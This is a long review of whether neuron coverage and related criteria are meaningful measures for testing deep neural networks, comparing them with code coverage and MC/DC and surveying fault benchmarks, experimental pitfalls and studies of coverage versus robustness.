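*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) explains why structural coverage works for ordinary programs. Inputs that cover the same part of a program tend to either all cause an error or all run correctly, so a tester can try one and skip the rest. High coverage also requires varied inputs, some of which reach parts of the program where there may be rare errors.

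Some tools for testing networks assume that the same holds for neurons. *DeepTest* (2017), which generates road scenes for testing driving networks, treats inputs with similar neuron coverage as equivalent, assuming that the network behaves similarly for all of them. The two sevens in the table above would count as equivalent, although the network classifies only one correctly.

Adversarial examples suggest that such cases are common. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, report that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that these criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. If so, one correctly classified picture is weak evidence that the network will classify other pictures in the same region correctly. The finding also supports the suspicion that coverage-guided tools find failures by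 searching for small changes that fool the network, rather than by raising coverage. Li and colleagues think this explanation is more likely, though they describe their evidence as preliminary.

The finding matters most to a tester who is looking for adversarial examples. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, distinguishes this task from testing how well a network handles new, natural inputs. It compares the difference to that between trying to break into a program and checking that it works. Coverage might be useless for finding adversarial examples and still help a tester collect varied handwriting to test the network on natural inputs.

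Li and colleagues also question whether looking for individual failures makes sense. They argue that some errors are expected, that nobody can explain a single failure well enough to repair the network, and that accuracy depends on the operational profile. They conclude that testing should estimate accuracy in use. They use the activations of the whole last hidden layer to choose a representative sample of pictures to label, rather than to record which neurons the tests have covered.

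This is a good argument for a bank that wants to know how many digits its cheque reader will misread. It is weaker where one rare mistake could be a disaster, as with a driving network. Individual failures can also be useful even if nobody can explain them. Pei and colleagues found that retraining on pictures generated by DeepXplore improved accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial pictures.

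### No separate place for bad inputs

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, identify another difference. A well-written program usually checks its input before doing anything with it:

```
if valid(x):
    return answer(x)
else:
    return error(x)
```

If a tester gives this program nonsense, the input covers the check and the error message, but none of the code that computes answers. A coverage report shows these parts of the code separately. A digit classifier has no such check. It puts a picture of random specks through the same layers as a picture of a seven and outputs one of the ten digits, so both pictures count towards the same coverage total.

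Dola and colleagues measured neuron coverage in LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, using the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid pictures that DeepXplore generated. A separate model of the training data decided which pictures were valid. The valid pictures activated 36 neurons and the invalid ones 35. Together they activated 42, so adding the invalid pictures raised coverage from 69.2% to 80.8%. A tester cannot tell from the coverage figure how much of it comes from pictures the network was never meant to read. Another 100 valid pictures might also have raised coverage, so the example doesn't show that invalid pictures are especially good at raising it.

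High coverage can mislead even when all the inputs are valid. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) suggests that high coverage may only mean the test set shares the training set's biases. Suppose a network learned to read digits only from the handwriting of Census Bureau employees. Its neurons would respond to features of that handwriting, and a test set with more of it could cover all of those neurons. If students write their fours in a way the network never learned to recognise, the network may have no neuron for that feature, so the coverage report would not show that the tests missed it.

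### The same function with different coverage

Neuron coverage can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. The example below follows from the formula for a neuron and isn't taken from a published experiment.

Suppose an input gives the three neurons of a layer the activations 0, 0.8 and 1.0. DeepXplore's scaling leaves these values unchanged, because the smallest is already 0 and the largest is 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the input activates two of the three neurons.

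Now multiply the third neuron's incoming weights and its bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10. For any positive number $c$,

$$\max(0, c\,u) = c \max(0, u), \qquad \frac{w}{c} \times c\,v = w\,v$$

The third neuron's activation becomes ten times as large, but the weights that multiply it in the next layer are a tenth of their original size. The products are unchanged, so the network gives the same output as the original for every possible input.

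| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | |
| After scaling | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Activations in the changed network | 0 | 0.8 | 10 | |
| After scaling | 0 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |

Coverage falls from 67% to 33% because the second neuron is no longer covered, even though its weights and activation haven't changed. Both networks have the same outputs, so they also have the same accuracy and the same failures. The test is therefore equally good for both, and at least one of the coverage figures must describe the test poorly.

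Byun and colleagues describe a similar case with two activation functions. Sigmoid always gives a value above 0, so at a threshold of 0 a single input covers every sigmoid neuron. Tanh gives values between −1 and 1, so the same test suite scores lower on a network that uses it. The scores can differ even if the two networks compute the same function. Because $\tanh(z/2) = 2\,\text{sigmoid}(z) - 1$, a developer can convert one kind of network into the other by adjusting the weights and biases.

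Some criteria don't have this weakness. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 also multiplies the range it had in training by 10, so DeepGauge's k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage stay the same. Sign-sign coverage also stays the same, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. Top-k coverage can change because it compares the sizes of different neurons' activations, and surprise scores can change because they combine those activations into one distance.

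Splitting one neuron into two identical copies, each with half of the original outgoing weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes full sign-sign coverage impossible. Sign-sign coverage requires one neuron to change sign alone, and the two copies always change sign together, so no test can cover a pair that starts from either copy. A trained network may not contain exact copies, but neurons that nearly always respond together would make coverage almost as hard to reach.

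### Ordinary code has the same problem

These examples would be decisive if code coverage depended only on what a program does. It doesn't. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, compared two ways of writing the same calculation. One version uses two steps:

```
first = a or b
result = first and c
```

The other does it in one:

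```
result = (a or b) and c
```

They then considered these four tests.

| Test | a | b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | true | true | true | true |

The tests achieve 100% MC/DC on the two-step version, but only 33% on the one-step version by the paper's way of counting. In tests 1 and 2, c is false, so the result is false whatever a and b are. MC/DC on the two-step version still counts the change in "first", even though it never affects the result. All four tests would therefore still pass if the programmer had written "a or b" by mistake instead of "a and b".

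Rajan and colleagues repeated the comparison on six civil aviation systems that handled cockpit displays and flight guidance. They generated tests that reached all the achievable MC/DC on a version of each system made of simple steps, then ran the same tests on an equivalent version with the steps combined. On the second version, the tests reached 70.5% of the achievable coverage on average and 13.6% in the worst case.

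Code coverage shares some of the other weaknesses. The lists [4, 6, 0] and [0, 6, 0] take the same path through the zero counter, which returns 1 for both. That is right for the first list and wrong for the second, so inputs that cover the same code aren't always alike either. Sekhon's objection to neuron coverage, that wrong behaviour remains after it reaches 100%, also applies to statement coverage, because the zero counter still has its fault after every statement has been covered. A coverage report also won't show that the programmer forgot to write a feature.

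Sensitivity to structure is therefore not enough reason to reject neuron coverage, unless one would also reject MC/DC. Rajan and colleagues did not reject MC/DC, but called for either a criterion that gives the same result however the code is written, or a standard way of arranging code before measuring it. Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) followed up in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, using mutants of four aviation systems to find out which version gave better tests. When run on the combined version, tests built on the simple version found 18% to 99% fewer faults than tests built on the combined version. Gay and colleagues therefore recommended measuring MC/DC on the combined version.

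A similar repair is possible for networks. Dividing each neuron's activation by its largest value on the training data would remove the effect of the rescaling above, and DeepGauge's ranges already do much the same. But a criterion unaffected by rescaling may still measure nothing useful. Gay and colleagues could recommend one version of the code because they had counted the faults that each set of tests found. The rescaling example gives no such reason to prefer one version of the network, because both versions fail on the same inputs.

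Testers can also do less with coverage results for a neural network than for code. *Structural Testing*, a textbook chapter, explains that testers often use coverage more to find missing tests than to decide whether they have finished. This works well for code, because a programmer can read a line that no test has run and work out what input would reach it. Byun and colleagues ask what a tester should do about an uncovered neuron, and for most neurons there is no good answer yet. A program can search for a picture that activates the neuron, but the tester still won't know what kind of case the picture represents.

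Statement coverage is a rough proxy but still useful for testing code. Neuron coverage might likewise lead testers to more varied pictures, even if single neurons mean very little. The conceptual argument can't settle by itself whether it does, and Huang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. That question needs experiments, and the early ones cited in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* found no significant correlation between coverage and a network's accuracy or its robustness to attack. Huang and colleagues ask for "careful validation", which for MC/DC meant planting faults and counting how many the tests found.

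## What would show that a testing method works on neural networks?

Planting faults is a good way to check MC/DC, because MC/DC is meant to help testers find faults. Methods for testing neural networks have more varied purposes. Their designers make at least five different claims about them, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

### Five different claims

The claim most like the one made for code coverage is that a method measures test adequacy, so test suites with higher scores detect more faults. Byun and colleagues call the usual version the "strong coverage hypothesis", which predicts "at least a moderate statistical correlation" between coverage and fault detection. To check it, a researcher needs many suites with different scores and a way to count the faults each suite detects that doesn't depend on the score.

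Other methods claim to find failures. Byun and colleagues measure this by the share of inputs in a suite $T$ that the network $h$ gets wrong:

$$\text{failure rate}(T) = \frac{|\{(x, y) \in T : h(x) \neq y\}|}{|T|}$$

If a digit classifier misreads 1% of the pictures in a large pool, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten that it misreads. A testing method that picks 1,000 pictures from the same pool, 50 of them misread, is clearly better than chance at finding failures.

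A single fault can cause many failures. Suppose a digit classifier misreads sevens with a bar through them because its training set had none. A tool that takes one barred seven and shifts it slightly in 50 ways will find 50 failures, all with the same cause. To claim that a method finds distinct faults, a researcher has to know what caused the failures. The researcher can add barred sevens to the training set, retrain, and see which failures disappear, or plant faults deliberately and so know the causes from the start.

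Researchers may also claim that a method helps improve the model, usually by choosing or generating pictures for retraining. The evidence for this is that the retrained model is more accurate on pictures not used in retraining than a model retrained on the same number of randomly chosen pictures.

Finally, if a method is meant to predict how the network will behave in use, its test suite has to resemble the operational profile. Byun and colleagues check this with a score they call semantic balance, which is 1 when a suite has the same mix of labels as the training data and lower when the mix differs. This check is weak, because a suite with the right mix of digits would score 1 even if one person wrote all the sevens. It would be better to estimate the cheque reader's accuracy from the suite and compare the estimate with its actual accuracy on the next month's cheques.

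Finding failures and estimating accuracy can require different test suites. A suite of 1,000 pictures with 400 failures is excellent for finding failures, but a tester who treated it as a fair sample would conclude that a 99% accurate network is 60% accurate.

### Rules for a coverage criterion

A score meant to measure coverage should also behave like coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that three properties from ordinary software testing should carry over to neural networks.

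Adding a test must never lower the score. If suite $Y$ has all the tests in suite $X$, and perhaps some more, then

$$X \subseteq Y \implies f(X) \le f(Y)$$

Adding a test should not lower a suite's score, because a new test cannot undo what the earlier tests exercised. A score based on the average distance between tests can break this rule, even though it looks reasonable. Suppose three tests lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a line. The tests at 0 and 10 alone score 10. Adding the test at 5 lowers the score to 6.7, although the larger suite finds everything that the smaller one does.

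The score must not depend on the order of the tests either. The tester might try to fix the average-distance score by ignoring any test that lowers it. If the tests come in the order 0, 10, 5, the tester ignores the 5 and the score stays at 10. If they come in the order 0, 5, 10, each new test raises the score, which ends at 6.7. The same three tests then have two scores, and neither is more correct.

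The score should also have a known maximum, so that a tester can express it as a percentage and decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is often impractical even for ordinary code, but developers can choose a sensible target below it. Kim and colleagues also show that Neural Coverage, a criterion from 2023, has no maximum and cannot satisfy both the other rules at once.

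Neuron coverage satisfies all three rules, but so does counting the grey values at each pixel, which isn't a sound way to judge a test suite. A score that satisfies the rules can be used as a measure of coverage, but it may have no connection to faults. The rules also don't apply to methods that don't claim to measure coverage. For example, held-out accuracy falls whenever a tester adds a picture that the network misreads, as an estimate of accuracy should.

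### What counts as a fault?

An experiment on fault detection needs faults, and Kim and colleagues list several things that researchers call faults in a neural network: adversarial examples, ordinary wrong predictions, coding errors, and badly chosen settings. Strictly, adversarial examples and wrong predictions are failures, while coding errors and bad settings are faults that may cause failures.

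Most evaluations of coverage criteria have used adversarial examples. These are convenient because an attack program can produce thousands of them and nobody has to label them, since the correct label is usually that of the original picture. They also matter to anyone whose network has to withstand attack.

Adversarial examples are poor stand-ins for faults, partly because they are too easy to find. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) tested a network that classified 94.8% of ordinary photographs correctly. Under a strong attack, its accuracy on 1,000 test pictures fell to zero. If every picture has an adversarial example close by, finding a thousand of them mainly shows that a tool can search near a thousand pictures. Ghamizi and colleagues add that many similar failures surround each one, so the count can grow almost without limit while the tester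 learns little.

Adversarial examples are also only one kind of problem. Byun and colleagues contrast a network that confuses a mule with a donkey, which look alike, with one that confuses a donkey with a cat because somebody altered the picture. They say nobody knows whether resistance to such alterations correlates with good performance on ordinary pictures. A criterion that responds strongly to adversarial examples might therefore be useless for finding mistakes like confusing a mule with a donkey.

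Kim and colleagues object to some researchers' practice of rating coverage criteria by whether they score a suite of adversarial examples higher than an ordinary test set. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a rare fault may cover very little of the program, and a large suite that finds no faults may cover nearly all of it. A criterion that gave the adversarial suite a lower score could therefore be working properly.

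One proposal is to compare test suites where one contains the other. A suite of 2,000 pictures that includes all of a 1,000-picture suite is at least as strong, whatever one assumes about faults, so the pair can be used to measure how sensitive each criterion is to the difference. This avoids a doubtful assumption about faults, but a criterion could respond to every added picture and still be a bad guide to which pictures to add.

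### Collecting real faults

The alternative is to use faults that developers have actually made. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) examined 1,059 items from GitHub, where developers share and discuss code, and from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They found 375 faults of 92 types, in five groups: the structure of the model, the shape and format of data passing through it, training, the use of graphics processors, and the use of software libraries. A separate survey of 21 developers confirmed their findings, as at least half had met each of 13 of the 15 categories they were asked about.

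Training faults were the largest group, including wrong labels, too little data, missing preprocessing, and bad settings such as a learning rate that is too high. Many of these faults leave the code looking correct. One interviewee had loaded pictures with the colour channels in the wrong position and was surprised that the program still ran.

The interviews and the online material revealed very different sets of problems. Wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews but once online, and too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews but never online. Humbatova and colleagues explain that developers can't usually solve such problems by asking a question online. This matters for testing research because most collections of real faults come from online questions.

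Collecting the faults is also slow. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) provides 100 faults that other researchers can reproduce, along with the data and software versions needed. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reports that Morovati and colleagues could reproduce only 3.48% of GitHub issues and 2.93% of Stack Overflow posts about faults in deep learning.

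Even the finished collections contain many unrealistic faults. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) checked five collections, including the one by Morovati and colleagues. It counted a fault as realistic if the faulty code and the repair matched those in the original report, the training data was the same, and the data was realistic. In the revised version of the study, only 47 of 305 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions.

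In one of the failed cases, a developer had asked on Stack Overflow why a digit classifier got only 10% of digits right. According to the accepted answer, the code rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, probably because of a typo. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. But the collection's "repaired" version also changed the activation functions and batch size, so a researcher who used it would be studying several changes at once. In another case, the developer wanted to classify MNIST digits but had posted code with made-up data (10,000 rows of ones and 10,000 rows of zeros), which the collection also used.

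Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults by running the faulty and repaired programs 20 times each. For faults that lowered accuracy, the worst repaired run had to be at least as good as the best faulty run. They reproduced 49 faults (54%), and 46 of those behaved consistently in all runs. An earlier version of the study reported a reproduction rate of 52%.

Even fewer of these faults are useful for testing trained models. Of the 49 reproduced faults, 29 came from a collection about arrays with the wrong shape, for which the researchers had dropped the two conditions on training data. Those faults make the program stop with an error message, so any input reveals them and they can't show whether one test suite is better than another. The other four collections provide only 17 consistent faults. By comparison, Defects4J, a standard collection for ordinary software, has 835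 faults from 17 Java projects. Because of this shortage, many researchers plant artificial faults instead, which raises the question of whether artificial faults resemble real ones.

### Suite size and the precedent of ordinary code

Even with well-chosen faults, an experiment can show a strong link between coverage and failures where none exists. Suppose that each picture has a 2% chance of activating any given neuron and, independently, a 1% chance of making the network fail. The expected coverage of a suite with $n$ pictures is then $1 - 0.98^n$ and the expected number of failures is $0.01n$, so both rise with the size of the suite.

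| Pictures in the suite | Expected neuron coverage | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 87% | 1 |
| 200 | 98% | 2 |

Coverage and failures both rise with suite size, so a researcher who compared suites of different sizes would find a strong correlation between them. But among suites of 100 pictures, those with higher coverage would have no more failures than the others. The failure rate would be 1% at every size.

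Researchers studying ordinary code met this problem first. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs, the largest with about 724,000 lines of code. They built 31,000 test suites by picking at random from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). For each suite, they measured three kinds of coverage and counted the mutants it killed.

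When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of test suites, suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, with a moderate to high correlation. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation fell to between low and moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better than statement coverage at predicting how many mutants a suite killed. They concluded that coverage is good for finding parts of a program that need more tests, but a bad target for the quality of a suite.

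But a study of 250 Java projects, published at the same conference, found a strong correlation between statement coverage and the share of mutants killed. Holmes later co-wrote a reply to his own paper. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should not hold suite size fixed in this way. Developers who aim for higher coverage write more tests to get it, and small suites with high coverage hardly exist in practice. Randomly drawn suites of the same size also tend to have similar coverage, which leaves little variation from which to measure a correlation.

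Chen and colleagues propose a comparison closer to the choice a tester actually makes. The researcher adds tests one by one, keeping each only if it raises coverage, until coverage stops rising. If this takes 40 tests, the researcher compares them with 40 tests chosen at random to see whether choosing by coverage works better than chance. Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults from Defects4J, so their comparison doesn't depend on mutants.

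The same comparison works for neural networks, and Byun and colleagues use a version of it. They choose every test suite from one large pool, limit all suites to the same number of pictures, and include a random-selection baseline, which DeepGauge's main experiment lacked.

Code coverage remains useful even though its link to fault detection is disputed, which is mildly encouraging for neuron coverage. But an uncovered neuron gives a tester much less guidance than an uncovered line of code, so neuron coverage needs a statistical link to faults more than statement coverage does.

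### How weak comparisons change the result

Things other than suite size can also mislead. Ghamizi and colleagues identified ten hazards in experiments on testing neural networks, then looked for them in 30 papers published between 2018 and 2022 in leading software-engineering conferences and journals.

Four hazards concern the network under test. It may be out of date, have no defence against attack, have poorly tuned settings, or have been trained without data augmentation, the standard practice of adding altered copies of the training pictures. Three concern measurement. Researchers may use unsuitable measures of success, test on the same pictures that the retraining data came from, or rely on weak attacks. The remaining three concern retraining. Researchers may not check whether extra training would have helped even without new tests, may leave out data augmentation, or may omit a comparison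 with adversarial training, which trains a network on new adversarial examples generated at each step.

All 30 papers handled at least three hazards inadequately. Sixteen relied on measures that Ghamizi and colleagues consider misleading, such as the number of failures found. Twenty-one showed no improvement in the network's accuracy, resistance to attack, or performance on somewhat different data.

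That last figure mostly reflects researchers who didn't try to improve a model, rather than attempts that failed, since Ghamizi and colleagues also report that 21 papers retrained no network. They think improvement should be part of the definition of testing for machine learning. Someone who wants to know whether a cheque reader is good enough to buy could reasonably disagree, since they can find out by testing it without improving anything. But researchers who claim that their tests help to improve models need to show it.

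Their own experiments are more convincing. They used six networks that classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, and five of the networks already had defences against attack. In one experiment, they retrained a defended network on pictures chosen by neuron coverage, together with adversarial versions of those pictures. They tested the retrained network on separate pictures, then repeated the experiment using the same original pictures for both retraining and testing.

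| | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| After retraining, separate test pictures | 88.0% | 50.4% |
| After retraining, shared test pictures | 95.2% | 62.7% |

Retraining made the network worse on both measures when it was tested on separate pictures, but seemed to make it better on both when it was tested on shared pictures. Seven of the 30 papers had tested retrained networks on shared pictures.

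Another experiment compared a weak attack with a strong one. The weak attack, the fast gradient sign method, works out for each pixel which direction of change would raise the loss, and takes one step that way:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial x}\right)$$

The weaker attack works like a training step, except that it changes the picture instead of the weights and increases the loss instead of reducing it. The stronger attack, AutoAttack, combines several more thorough searches. Both could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255.

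Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the undefended network on adversarial examples, with and without using neuron coverage to choose the pictures. Under the weak attack, the two versions were about equally accurate, at 67.9% with coverage and 68.9% without. Under the strong attack, accuracy was 23.8% with coverage and 36.6% without. A researcher who used only the weak attack would have thought the network fairly safe and missed that choosing pictures by coverage had made it less safe. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the version without coverage trained on the full training set, while the version with coverage replaced half of it with a smaller selection. But a third version, which replaced half with ordinary altered copies, still reached 33.1% under the strong attack.

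Gradient attacks find adversarial examples without measuring coverage. To show that measuring coverage helps, a coverage-guided tool has to find more adversarial examples than a gradient attack does, or more varied ones, with the same computing time and the same limit on changes to the picture.

The sources disagree about whether experiments need to be repeated. Ghamizi and colleagues repeated theirs five times, found a standard deviation below 1%, and concluded that repetition adds little. That conclusion is reasonable for the large gaps above, in experiments that start from already trained networks, but it isn't safe when two methods differ by only a point or two, or when each network starts from new random weights. Jahangirova and colleagues ran every program 20 times and still found three reproduced faults that behaved inconsistently. Ahmed and colleagues also train every faulty and repaired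 model several times.

### A sound experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether neuron coverage helps a tester choose pictures that reveal faults in a digit classifier. The researcher should fix the activation threshold and the number of pictures the tester can label, say 100, in advance. Trying many thresholds and reporting the best one would make almost any criterion look good.

The researcher then collects 30 faults, including wrong labels, missing preprocessing and bad settings, and uses real ones wherever possible. The researcher needs to train each faulty version and the correct version 20 times from different random starting weights, because even a correctly trained network misreads some digits.

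The test pictures come from a large pool of readable, labelled digits written by people whose handwriting was not in the training set. For each faulty network, a program chooses 100 pictures by their neuron coverage on that network, because a real tester would have no correct network to measure. It also chooses 100 pictures at random, and repeats both selections many times.

A suite detects the fault if the faulty network misreads more of the suite's pictures than any of the 20 correctly trained networks does. If the correct networks misread between 0 and 3 of the 100 pictures, the faulty network has to misread at least 4. The researcher also has to run the whole procedure on another 20 correctly trained networks to see how often it gives a false alarm.

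Neuron coverage is a useful way to choose tests for this network if suites chosen by coverage detect 20 of the 30 faults on average, random suites detect 11, and false alarms are equally rare for both. If the averages are 12 and 11, choosing tests by coverage probably isn't worth the extra effort, even if the suites reach high coverage.

To test whether the chosen pictures also improve the network, the researcher would retrain one copy of it on those pictures and another on 100 random pictures, for the same number of steps. A third copy would get the extra steps on the old training data alone. The researcher would then test all three on digits from a new group of writers, using no pictures from the pool.

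A good result on MNIST would still need to be repeated on harder data. Ghamizi and colleagues consider MNIST unsuitable for this research because networks already classify its digits almost perfectly. The full design requires 640 training runs before any retraining begins, which takes little compute for a digit classifier but far too much for a very large network.

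## Does higher neuron coverage mean a better test set?

Most experiments on the coverage criteria proposed between 2017 and 2019 found no reliable link between higher coverage and better tests. Several groups ran these experiments in 2019 and 2020, on networks that classify pictures or steer cars. Surprise coverage did better than the other criteria in one large study, but only with a particular setting. Most of the experiments count a successful attack as a defect, so they are better evidence about adversarial examples than about ordinary errors such as misread handwriting.

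### Coverage and resistance to attack

If coverage works for networks as it does for code, retraining a network on high-coverage tests should make it harder to fool. Dong, Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in 100 networks (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each in three ways. They then retrained each network three times, adding the adversarial examples from a different attack each time, to produce the other 75.

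For each network, they measured neuron coverage, DeepGauge's criteria, surprise, and two estimates of robustness, which is resistance to small changes in the input. One of these estimates, the CLEVER score, approximates the smallest change to a picture that could alter the network's answer. They compared the measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

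Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score (−0.16 to −0.29), so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly easier to fool. Only strong neuron activation coverage had a positive correlation, which was low and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

A serious weakness of this comparison is that Dong and colleagues used the same standard test set for every network trained on the same collection, so they were comparing networks rather than test sets. A network's design can change its coverage a great deal. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), Li, Mao and colleagues measured coverage on networks of different designs and depths. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage was 41.5% on a 19-layer VGG network and 75.4% on a 21-layer ResNet network. Coverage fell as VGG networks got deeper, but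 on MNIST it rose from 23.8% on the shallowest LeNet network to 67.1% on the deepest. With differences this large between designs, comparing networks gives little evidence about whether one test set is better than another for a given network.

In a more relevant comparison, Dong and colleagues measured how much the adversarial examples used to retrain each network had raised the test set's coverage, and how much retraining had raised robustness. They found no significant correlation, except that larger gains in top-k coverage went with smaller gains in the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. But the attacks had generated these examples without regard to coverage, so the comparison still didn't test the effect of choosing tests by coverage.

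In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) generated a large set of adversarial examples, picked the 250 that raised coverage most, and added them to the training set. They repeated this ten times and trained a network on each larger set. For LeNet-1, a digit classifier, coverage rose as they added images, but none of their measures of robustness improved steadily. Across eight networks and three image datasets, nearly all the correlations between coverage and robustness were weak.

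Retraining is partly random, so steady improvement is a lot to expect, and the weak correlations are better evidence than the uneven progress. The 2,500 added pictures were also few compared with the 60,000 in the MNIST training set. Yan and colleagues didn't compare them with 2,500 adversarial examples chosen at random, which would have shown whether choosing by coverage had any effect.

### Raising coverage on purpose

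Ordinary attacks change neuron coverage very little, which makes it hard to see what higher coverage does. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore modified two standard attacks to raise coverage as well as fool the network. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each, using four networks trained on MNIST, two trained on CIFAR-10, and two that steer a car from camera pictures.

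The first of the two attacks, Carlini-Wagner, looks for a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that makes the network $h$ give a wrong answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a third term, called a regulariser:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c\, L\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) + \lVert \delta \rVert + \lambda \sum_{l} D\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

$y$ is the correct label. The first term is small when the network gets the picture wrong, and the second is small when the picture has barely changed. In the third term, $\text{out}_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $U$ is a perfectly even distribution, and $D$ measures how far the activations are from $U$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much evenness matters, and the constant $c$ sets how much fooling the network matters.

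Suppose a layer's four neurons have activations 4, 1, 0 and 2. Treating each activation as a share of the total gives $D$ = 0.43. If a change to the picture makes the activations 2, 2, 2 and 1, $D$ falls to 0.03. With DeepXplore's scaling and a threshold of 0.5, the first set covers one neuron and the second covers three. Making activations more even therefore tends to bring more neurons over the threshold.

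The regulariser usually raised coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by an average of 17% of its original value. The regulariser was less reliable on the driving networks, and on one of them coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether suites with higher coverage were better in three ways. They measured defect detection by the share of pictures that fooled the network. They measured naturalness with two scores other researchers had developed for computer-generated pictures. One measures how clearly recognisable each picture is and how varied the set is, and the other measures how far the set is from the original pictures. They didn't apply these scores to MNIST, because both depend on features of natural photographs.

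The third property, which they call output impartiality, is whether the network's answers are spread evenly over the classes. They used a measure from ecology called Pielou's evenness. If $p_i$ is the share of pictures that the network puts in class $i$, and there are $k$ classes, then

$$\text{evenness} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log k}$$

A suite scores 1 if the network outputs each of the ten digits equally often, and 0 if it always outputs the same digit, such as "7". Every suite started with equal numbers of pictures from each class, so any unevenness in the outputs came from the attack or from mistakes the network already made before the attack.

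For each property they calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage, and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong positive correlations between neuron coverage and defect detection came from one digit classifier under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under the other attack, the same network had weak negative correlations at the same thresholds. Answers also became less evenly spread across classes, partly because pictures of some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed pictures towards those classes.

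The claim in the paper's abstract that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected" is stronger than the results support. A fairer summary is that coverage had no consistent relationship with defect detection in these suites. The 33 negative correlations include values as small as −0.04, and only one was strong. The average correlation across the networks was between −0.08 and 0.10 in seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. In about 23% of the suites, every picture fooled the network, so defect detection could not vary among them.

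The regulariser may also explain some of the negative results. The attack has to fool the network and even out its activations at the same time, and improving one can worsen the other. On average, 65% of pictures fooled the network when $\lambda$ was 0, 53% when it was 1, and 35% when it was 100,000. These results show that raising coverage is a poor way to improve an attack, but not that a higher-coverage suite of unaltered pictures is worse.

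Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation, not a causal effect, and that they "do not claim that NC [neuron coverage] is useless". They warn against using coverage as the goal when generating tests, because a tool can raise it by making pictures less natural. The evidence for that warning is fairly good, since 44 of the 64 correlations with naturalness were negative.

### Coverage-guided tools against gradient attacks

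Yan and colleagues also compared projected gradient descent (PGD) with DeepHunter, a fuzzer that uses DeepGauge's criteria to decide which altered pictures to keep. PGD repeats the fast gradient sign method's step many times, pulling the picture back within a fixed distance of the original after each step.

Each method generated 1,000 pictures for each of eight networks. Three of the networks read house numbers in street photographs from a collection called SVHN.

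| Network | Misclassified, DeepHunter | Misclassified, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 92.5% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 90.0% | 100% |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 84.3% | 100% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| House numbers, network 1 | 61.7% | 100% |
| House numbers, network 2 | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers, network 3 | 64.4% | 100% |

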